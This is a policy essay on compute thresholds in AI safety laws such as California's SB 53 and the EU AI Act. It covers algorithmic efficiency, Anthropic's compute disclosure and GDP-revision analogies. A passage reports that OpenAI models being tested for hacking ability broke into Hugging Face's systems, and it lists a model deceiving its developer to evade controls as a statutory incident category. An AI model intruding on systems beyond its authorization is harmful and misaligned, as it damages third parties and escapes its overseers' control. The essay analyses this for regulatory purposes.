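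It's less clear why there is a main dimension. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for a compute threshold because in a contingent world a developer could focus entirely on one dangerous skill, such as hacking, and build a model that excels at it with fairly modest compute. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent view, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

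*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares compute directly with performance instead of prediction error, using data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, higher training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. This strongly supports using compute to find the most capable models. Over the whole data set, the identity of the developer explains 14 to 18 percent of the differences, and the paper also finds large differences in how efficiently individual models turn compute into performance.

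### From capability to risk

No dataset like Seshat exists for AI catastrophes. The events that California's law describes are too rare for anyone to calculate how often they follow from models of different sizes. The case for a link between capability and risk therefore rests mainly on reasoning. A model must be able to help design a weapon before there is any risk that it will.

How much harm a model causes depends on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of people who want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. More capable models are also more reliable in some ways, which lowers the risk of accidents. They conclude that there isn't enough data to tell whether this outweighs the greater harm a widely used model can do when it fails.

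Hooker goes further and calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A model with safety training and one without it can have the same training compute, and a compute threshold treats them alike. Some risks do grow with scale. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data. But these problems already appear in models far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so they don't justify a threshold there. Hooker finds no clearer basis for the European threshold than for the American one.

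President Biden's executive order also set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that amount. Hooker found no clear sign that the models above this threshold were riskier than earlier ones, which suggests that the government set it in the wrong place.

The essay's best-known examples are small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula (six times parameters times tokens), Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10²³. Falcon therefore had more than 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute, which makes the example a little weaker than it looks. A regulator who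 ranked the two models by compute would still have placed the worse one higher.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this, and even cite Hooker on how crude a proxy compute is. They reply that a crude proxy is good enough for an initial filter, because later tests and risk assessments would reveal the difference between a model with safety training and one without. In their view, the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does.

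Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without some initial filter, every new model would have to go through expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which many startups couldn't afford. It also argues that new dangers will probably appear first at the frontier, and that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. It concedes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain ability in other ways, make this pattern less dependable.

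I think this reply is right about one kind of mistake and less convincing about the other.

If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and a round of tests, which correct the error. But a dangerous model below the threshold isn't tested, so nobody finds out about the error until something goes wrong. The threshold therefore works as a filter only if dangerous models are rare below it, which a correlation between compute and risk doesn't guarantee. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models with little compute could pose significant risks, and rely partly on other laws to deal with them.

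### High correlations and close cases

The range of cases in a data set has a large effect on its correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates can push such figures up. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so different tests are more likely to rank them differently.

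The same effect helps explain the other high figures. Seshat covers societies from villages to empires, and Jones and Klenow cover countries from Malawi to the United States. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compute at the performance frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by a random factor, which stands for better or worse data, methods and luck. Let this factor typically be about three in either direction, or more exactly, let its base-10 logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of compute is then

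r = √(V / (V + 0.25))

where V is the variance of log compute among the models in the comparison, and 0.25 is the variance from the random factor. If the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ FLOP, V is about 4.1 and the correlation is 0.97. If the comparison includes only models within about a factor of three of 10²⁶, V is about 0.083 and the correlation is 0.50. Compute and capability are related in exactly the same way in both cases.

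If danger begins at the capability of a typical model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP has practically no chance of being dangerous, so a threshold can safely exclude it and thousands like it. A threshold at 10²⁶ would also exclude a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which has about a 27 percent chance of being dangerous, and one just below 10²⁶, which has about an even chance.

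A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the threshold well below the point where it expects danger to begin. With a threshold of 10²⁵, a model just under the line would have only about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. But the law would also cover every model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and on these assumptions about four in five of those would be harmless.

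## Why does a fixed threshold drift away from its purpose?

In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their inflation-adjusted national income per person, with separate curves for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. Each curve, now called a Preston curve, rises steeply among poor countries and flattens out among rich ones. At the same income, people in the 1960s could expect to live several years longer than people in the 1930s, so income alone did not determine life expectancy.

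Life expectancy can therefore rise because a country gets richer and moves along the curve, or because the whole curve moves up. Preston separated the two by estimating how far life expectancy would have risen if incomes had grown as they did but the curve had stayed where it was. He concluded that income growth accounted for only about 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain between the 1930s and the 1960s, and the shift of the curve for the rest. He attributed much of the shift to health measures that poor countries could adopt without first becoming rich, such as vaccination, antibiotics and spraying against malarial mosquitoes.

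The split is rough because few poor countries kept good records of deaths in the 1930s. The shift covers every cause other than a country's own income, including medical research that richer countries paid for.

An aid agency that wanted to help countries where people died young could have selected them by income in the 1930s. If it had kept its threshold at the same real income, by the 1960s it would have been helping many countries whose people lived much longer than those it had meant to help, even if all its income figures were accurate. The World Bank's income thresholds are vulnerable to the same problem because the Bank raises them only for inflation. This accounts for changes in prices, but not for changes in how healthy people are at a given income.

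The same kind of shift causes the opposite mistake with compute thresholds, because the agency gives aid to countries below its line, while AI laws impose duties on models above theirs. As training methods improve, models below the threshold become more capable, and the law leaves out some that legislators would have wanted to cover.

### Algorithmic efficiency

What moves the curve in AI is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find better designs, cleaner data or better training procedures. If it improves by a factor of g every year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is

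C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. Suppose g is 3, and a certain level of capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Three years later it takes 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could then build the same model without reaching even the European threshold of 10²⁵. The requirement falls tenfold every 1 / log₁₀(g) years, which for a g of 3 is just over two years.

A g of 3 is a reasonable round number for the past. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language modeling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives a g of 2.8. Their uncertainty range of five to fourteen months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3.

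More recent estimates are further apart. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new data. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the period, better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a g of about 1.9.

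This estimate is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, and some improvements only make much difference in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might make training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times more efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If real gains behave like this, g varies with the size of the run, and experiments on small models will understate it for the models that the laws are about. Patel and Han also used only public recipes and data, while the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

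The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher figure, which concerns how quickly later developers match a capability level that others have already reached. One commenter objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models beat these easily, which makes progress look very fast. The commenter expects the method would give results similar to earlier estimates if these models were excluded.

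The table shows what each value of g implies for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

| Estimate | g per year | Compute needed after three years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (small models, public methods) | About 1.9 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years |
| Round figure for 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 months |

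The rate in the last row can't continue for three years. A single A100 chip at its rated peak could perform the resulting 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations in under three weeks, and nobody expects to train today's best models that way in 2029. But, as the commenter concedes, a high rate of catching up could well be real for the first year or so after a wasteful model reaches a new level. That matters to a regulator because if the first model with some dangerous ability took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP due to its developer's inefficiency, a more careful competitor might soon reach the same ability below 10²⁶, even if the best methods had hardly improved.

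### Has efficiency sped up in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

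Under a scaling law, loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows steadily and methods don't change, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires much faster growth in compute, better methods or data, or some combination of these.

These figures are rates of decline in loss, so they can't go into the formula as values of g. Calculating g from them would require knowing how much compute each model took, which AI companies usually keep secret.

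*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once, and the curve steepens at almost exactly that point. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary improvements within a few months, when much larger computing clusters were already available. The long flat stretch and the steep one after it would then be weak evidence of how fast the field as a whole is moving. This explanation fits the timing well, and the steep part of the curve covers less than a year at a single company, so it would be unwise to multiply anyone's g by seven.

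Tests of finished models don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR researchers noted in December that two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, had stayed on trend. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

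Pretraining loss could replace compute as the basis for thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on it, and hold off on crossing each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit stated in loss would adjust automatically for better pretraining methods, since a more efficient run reaches the same loss with less compute. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. If companies get better at that stage, a model with a given pretraining loss will be more capable than before, and the limit will drift as a compute threshold does.

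Even ordinary progress would soon erode a threshold's margin of safety. In the earlier made-up example, a model just below 10²⁶ had an even chance of being dangerous, and one just below 10²⁵ had about a 2 percent chance. After two years with a g of 3, every training run is as effective as one nine times larger was at the start. The model just below 10²⁶ is then almost certain to be dangerous, and the one just below 10²⁵ has about a 46 percent chance. A legislature that had set its threshold at 10²⁵ to leave a wide margin of safety would have lost nearly all of that margin.

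### More models cross the line

Training runs have also been getting bigger, which has the reverse effect on a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. At that rate, it quadruples every year. If the leading developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP this year and the whole industry keeps up this pace, the leader will use 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three years, and a developer with one sixty-fourth of the leader's compute will have reached 10²⁶. A threshold that only the leader crosses at first will then apply to companies three years behind.

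In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Center cites a projection by Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number would nearly double every year. The projection extends trends in the training compute of notable models, which Epoch AI defines as those that stand out in some way, for example by setting a record or being widely used. The total number of models above the threshold would be higher. The Center objects that lawmakers meant the threshold to cover a handful of systems, not a couple of hundred.

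Whether 200 models would be too many depends on what the threshold is for.

If the aim is to find every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should move down as efficiency improves. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could do that in 2025, a competently built one with the same compute could do it in 2030, and so could many smaller ones. The law should therefore cover all 200. But if the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, because they are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should move up as the largest training runs grow. Most of the 200 would then be a distraction.

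If g is 3 and the compute used in training runs quadruples every year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ should fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years for the first purpose and rise to 6.4 × 10²⁷ for the second, which is more than 1,700 times higher. An official told only to keep the threshold up to date would not know whether to divide it by 27 or multiply it by 64.

The laws are not very clear about which purpose they serve. California defines catastrophic risk as a fixed amount of harm, which points to the first purpose, but it calls the models it covers "frontier" models, which suggests the second. The EU AI Act leans toward the second. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the level that counts as high impact rises with the frontier. In keeping with that, Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and review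 it periodically. Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower theirs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

The Center also compares how the two laws allow for change. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds for reasons that include improvements in algorithms and hardware. As Ansari notes, the Act contains no formula for the adjustment. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, so the legislature would have to pass any new figure. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust part of the law by regulation, but amendments removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The same round of amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

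The World Bank can update its income lines every July without an argument because it uses a formula based on published price indices. Compute thresholds have no equivalent. An operation is the same in 2026 as in 2023, so there is no inflation to correct for. Algorithmic efficiency does change, but it has no agreed index, and each developer knows its own efficiency much better than any regulator does. A formula that assumed efficiency grew by a factor of 1.9 a year would have lowered a threshold by a factor of about 7 after three years, while one that assumed a factor of 3 a year would have lowered it by a factor of 27.

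### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less than 10²⁶. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

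*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from McCandlish that the figure covers both pretraining and later stages, such as reinforcement learning.

This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and a reputation for efficiency is good for its business. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and he used the information to argue for a rule that would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

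Because the statement is limited to "most", it could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, in the Mythos and Fable series, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the forum user Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN. If they did, California's SB 53 still covers the company's strongest models and makes Anthropic a frontier developer. But the law requires transparency and incident reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to produce them for its smaller models, however capable these are.

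Nesov also gives an example of how far the threshold might have drifted. It assumes that the model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient. Both figures are guesses. If they are right, a developer using the newer methods would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0, which is almost exactly the American threshold. Anthropic's original training run was comfortably above it. Another similar improvement in efficiency would put an equally good model well below the threshold.

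The disclosure also matters for forecasts of how many models will cross the line, because these depend partly on outside estimates of training compute. McCandlish's statement suggests that some of those estimates are too high. Nesov had guessed that Claude Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations each, and had to rework the estimate after the announcement. If other leading developers are also using less compute than outsiders suppose, there may be well under 200 models above 10²⁶ in 2030. The threshold would then be less likely to cover too many models, but more likely to miss capable ones.

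McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for AI research. This is plausible, since developers need a lot of it to test new methods before the final training run. Similarly, some of the vaccines and drugs that raised the Preston curve came from countries rich enough to pay for laboratories. But a threshold for a single run doesn't include the compute used to discover that run's methods.

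### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, had been in force for half a year, but the state took the view that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

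According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the law because the law relied solely on the 10²⁶ compute threshold. If so, this would be the clearest case yet of a compute threshold drifting from its purpose, because the model would have been dangerous enough to break into another company's systems but too small to count as a frontier model under the law.

There is another possible reason, however. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and its definition of these is narrow. It covers

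- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury,
- unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters that causes death or bodily injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about, and
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

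The Hugging Face break-in resembles some events the law is concerned with. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control among the catastrophic risks. But the law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so a break-in that hurts nobody and does modest damage would probably not qualify, even if the model had taken 10²⁸ FLOP to train. The term "reporting threshold" could equally refer to this definition or to the compute threshold.

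The evidence for McCandlish's explanation is fairly thin. He acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use, so he can't have known from Anthropic's own data that OpenAI's models were below 10²⁶. He may have been relying on something OpenAI or the state had said.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so if the models were too small for SB 53, they would have been too small for SB 1047 as well. Wiener's complaint makes more sense if the problem was something in SB 53 other than the threshold, although he may have had other differences between the bills in mind.

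California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider reporting of safety incidents, which would help if the definition of an incident was too narrow, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would help if OpenAI's models fell below the compute threshold. It also recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The governor's office summarizes these recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

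The incident shows that SB 53 missed something its author cares about, but it is weak evidence that the compute threshold was at fault. McCandlish's figures for Claude are much better evidence of drift.

### Should the line move to 10²⁵?

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish argues that the higher figure may now miss quite capable models. Because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of theirs, and considers that reasonable. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not only the size of single training runs.

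David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on November 30. He argued that it would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers whose systems are much less capable than the leading ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Rich companies can absorb those costs more easily, so the rule could protect them from competition. Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

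If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A well-funded startup could afford that, but very few could afford the roughly $140 million needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. As chips improve, both runs will become cheaper, so a fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller companies even if nobody changes it.

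But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If "large" meant annual revenue above $500 million, as it does in the state laws, almost no startup would qualify, whatever it spent on training. Sacks's objection would then apply mainly to a version of the rule without a revenue condition. The objection is stronger against the state laws, because they require transparency and incident reports from every developer above the compute threshold. Replacing 10²⁶ with 10²⁵ in SB 53 would extend those duties to startups, but not the costlier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

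Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ and McCandlish's statement could both be true, because Sacks was describing the leading models and McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases in one year. Another company might well have trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and Anthropic's largest model may have come closer to that figure than its other models did. Still, the two claims give very different impressions of how far the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is from the frontier. By Sacks's figure, a model at the threshold has about 1 percent of the compute of the leading models, whereas McCandlish's statement implies that some models that have advanced the frontier used less than ten times the threshold.

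The second comparison is more useful for setting a threshold. A regulator who wants to avoid missing dangerous models needs to know the least compute that can produce a frontier model, and Sacks's figure is closer to the most that anyone has used for one. If some frontier models already take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold at 10²⁶ is too high to cover them, even if others take 10²⁷.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would also drift. If g is 3, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP about two years from now would match a typical 10²⁶ model of today. With Patel and Han's lower figure, this would take under four years. If Congress passed such a rule in 2027 and it took effect a year later, half of the two-year period would have passed before any developer had to comply.

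## What goes into the count, and who decides?

A compute threshold's reach also depends on which operations a developer has to count. National income has the same problem. A recount once moved a country into a higher income class overnight, although its people were producing no more than before.

### Ghana and Nigeria

On November 5, 2010, Ghana's statistical office announced that the country's GDP was $25.6 billion, not $15.7 billion. The office had changed how it calculated GDP. Todd Moss explained in the Center for Global Development's *Ghana Says, Hey, Guess What?* (2010) that the 63 percent jump had nothing to do with Ghana's new oil, which would not start flowing until the next month.

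A statistical office can't survey a whole economy every year, so it measures everything in detail for a "base year" and then updates that picture annually with whatever data it has. Ghana's base year was 1993, before the country had most of its mobile phones and many of its private schools. When Ghana's statistical office moved the base year to 2006 and brought in new data, it found a great deal of business it had been missing. The economic historian Morten Jerven (2014), in *African growth miracle or statistical tragedy*, traces 72 percent of the resulting increase in measured GDP to services, 18 percent to agriculture and 10 percent to industry.

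A revision raised Ghana's GDP per person for 2009 from $659 to $1,109. The World Bank's line between low-income and lower-middle-income countries was then about $1,000, so the revision moved Ghana into the lower-middle-income group, as Jerven notes in *Poor Numbers*.

Shanta Devarajan, the World Bank's chief economist for Africa, attributed the increase mainly to Ghana's adoption of newer international accounting rules. Jerven disagrees because when 15 European countries made the same change, their GDP rose by an average of only 2.9 percent. Most of Ghana's increase came from activity that the old rules already covered but for which the office had no data. A rule about what to include therefore has little effect if nobody collects the figures. *Ghana's new national income data series* (Tribe and Huq, 2019) reports that a later revision, which combined newer rules with new surveys, raised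 Ghana's GDP by about another 30 percent.

Nigeria made a larger revision on April 6, 2014, replacing a base year of 1990. Yemi Kale, who ran the statistics bureau, said in a speech that the bureau had expanded its list of businesses from 83,733 to 851,628 (Kale, 2014, *Measuring Better*). The revision raised the GDP figure for 2010 by 59.5 percent and the forecast for 2013 by 89.2 percent.

*Measuring Better*, a set of questions and answers from the National Bureau of Statistics, explains the details. For telecommunications, the bureau had previously counted only the revenue and costs of active phone lines. Once it added text messages, internet service and handsets, and surveyed smaller companies, its estimate for 2010 became about 19 times as large. The film and music industry, which had no entry of its own in the old series, made up 1.4 percent of GDP in the forecast for 2013. The estimate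 for oil and gas fell by 42 percent after the bureau started taking the industry's costs from oil companies' annual reports. Those costs affect the estimate because GDP includes only an industry's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other businesses.

Nigeria stayed in the same income class. Its GDP per person for 2013 went from roughly $1,600 to roughly $3,000, and the lower-middle-income class then ran from about $1,000 to about $4,100. Ghana's smaller revision changed its class because Ghana had been closer to a class boundary. Nigeria's revision also lowered its ratio of public debt to GDP for 2012 from 19 percent to 11 percent, which made government borrowing look safer even though the government owed as much as before. The bureau told Nigerians that the new numbers did not make the country richer.

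Many other African countries were using old data too. In 2011, Jerven collected information on 37 sub-Saharan countries for *Poor Numbers* and found that only ten had a base year less than ten years old. He concludes that any ranking of these countries by GDP is misleading because their statistical offices use such different methods and data. Sources even disagree about which base year a country uses. In 2013, the African Development Bank listed Togo's as 2007 or later, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed it as 2000. A new base year can lower GDP as well as raise it. Botswana's GDP fell by 10 percent and Paraguay's by almost 12 percent.

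### What GDP leaves out on purpose

GDP's rules exclude some work altogether, so better data would not bring it into the count. The OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* explains that GDP includes food that families grow for themselves, the housing that homeowners provide for themselves, and the wages of paid domestic staff. It excludes unpaid cooking, cleaning, childcare and volunteering. If a father pays a nanny $20,000 a year, GDP includes that $20,000. If he gives up his job to look after the children instead, GDP loses his salary and the nanny's, even though the children are still cared for.

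The international rules for calculating GDP are in the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations Statistical Commission adopts and national offices apply. The 2025 edition still leaves unpaid household services out of GDP. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) explain that it encourages but does not require countries to estimate the value of this work in separate "extended" accounts. The United States already publishes such estimates. The BEA's *Research Spotlight* describes a more detailed version that would let officials see, for example, what families' care for elderly relatives is worth.

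The 2025 edition did change how countries account for natural resources. Under the 2008 edition, a country that pumped oil recorded the income from selling it and entered the loss of reserves elsewhere in the accounts, but now it must treat that loss as a cost of production, like wear on machinery (Singh 2025). This lowers *net* domestic product but not *gross* domestic product. The size of the cost depends on another choice of method. In experimental estimates, the IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) approximates it by the extractive industry's entire net operating surplus, roughly its profit.

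This change won't move any country across the World Bank's income lines, because those use a gross measure. If the Bank switched to a net measure, the measured income of an oil producer such as Guyana would fall, perhaps by a lot, even though nothing in Guyana had changed.

### Which operations count as training?

California and the EU each have their own rules for counting compute. SB 53, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ...", but gives no further detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover counting in an annex. For the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the annex gives examples. For the general-purpose threshold of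 10²³, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters.

| Computation | EU guidelines, 10²⁵ threshold | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data (text that another model wrote) | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
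| Training a teacher model (a larger model that the new one imitates) | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model (a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning) | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

**Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.** Both laws count these stages, but people dispute how much weight they deserve. Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay with policy writers at Google DeepMind, estimates that pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its law. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and added less than 10 percent to its compute, but it scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. A plain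 total weights every operation equally, even if an operation in later training improves the model far more than one in pretraining.

**Synthetic data.** In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The developer need not count any of that compute if the data is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell such data from other public text. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, according to Epoch AI. Newer methods are harder to classify. The developer of Kimi K2 had models write whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and grading rules, and it isn't obvious which of that computation counts as generating data.

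**Teacher models.** DistilBERT, an early "student" made by distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for about 3 percent of the training compute. Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note from 2024, that a company could train a teacher above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, never offer it in Europe, and sell a student that is nearly as capable and well below the threshold.

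The Commission's annex leaves the teacher model's training out of the student model's compute total. This is reasonable because one teacher can have dozens of students, and counting all of its training toward each of them would put even tiny models over the threshold. The argument against it is that much of what the student can do comes from the teacher.

The guidelines aren't entirely consistent, however. They treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model, and list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose, however much compute the distillation took. A provider that distills its own model could find support for either view.

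**Discarded runs.** In the EU, developers need not count compute that helps only by teaching the researchers something, such as compute used for exploratory projects and failed experiments with synthetic data. But suppose a developer trains ten complete models and releases the best. By the logic of the 100 samples, all ten runs should count, because the developer needed them to find the best one. If the other nine are experiments, only one run counts. The annex has no example that settles this. SB 53 refers to "the original training run", which suggests that only one run counts.

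**Inference.** Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that none of the compute thresholds covers the computation a model performs when it answers users. He argues that this leaves a large gap, since a model can make up for less training by thinking longer or by trying a problem many times. To use hypothetical figures, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that thinks longer or makes many attempts. Harned raises a related problem with a result that no single training run accounts for. Researchers combined six openly available models, each below 10²⁶, by passing their answers from one to another, and the combination beat GPT-4o on a test of following instructions.

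Adding inference compute to the training total would work badly because a model could then be classed as a frontier model just for having many customers. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters that generated a trillion tokens a day would use 8 × 10²³ FLOP a day and pass 10²⁶ FLOP after 125 days. A rule could instead limit the compute spent on a single answer, but it would then no longer be a rule about training.

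### One model, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 1.7 × 10²⁴.

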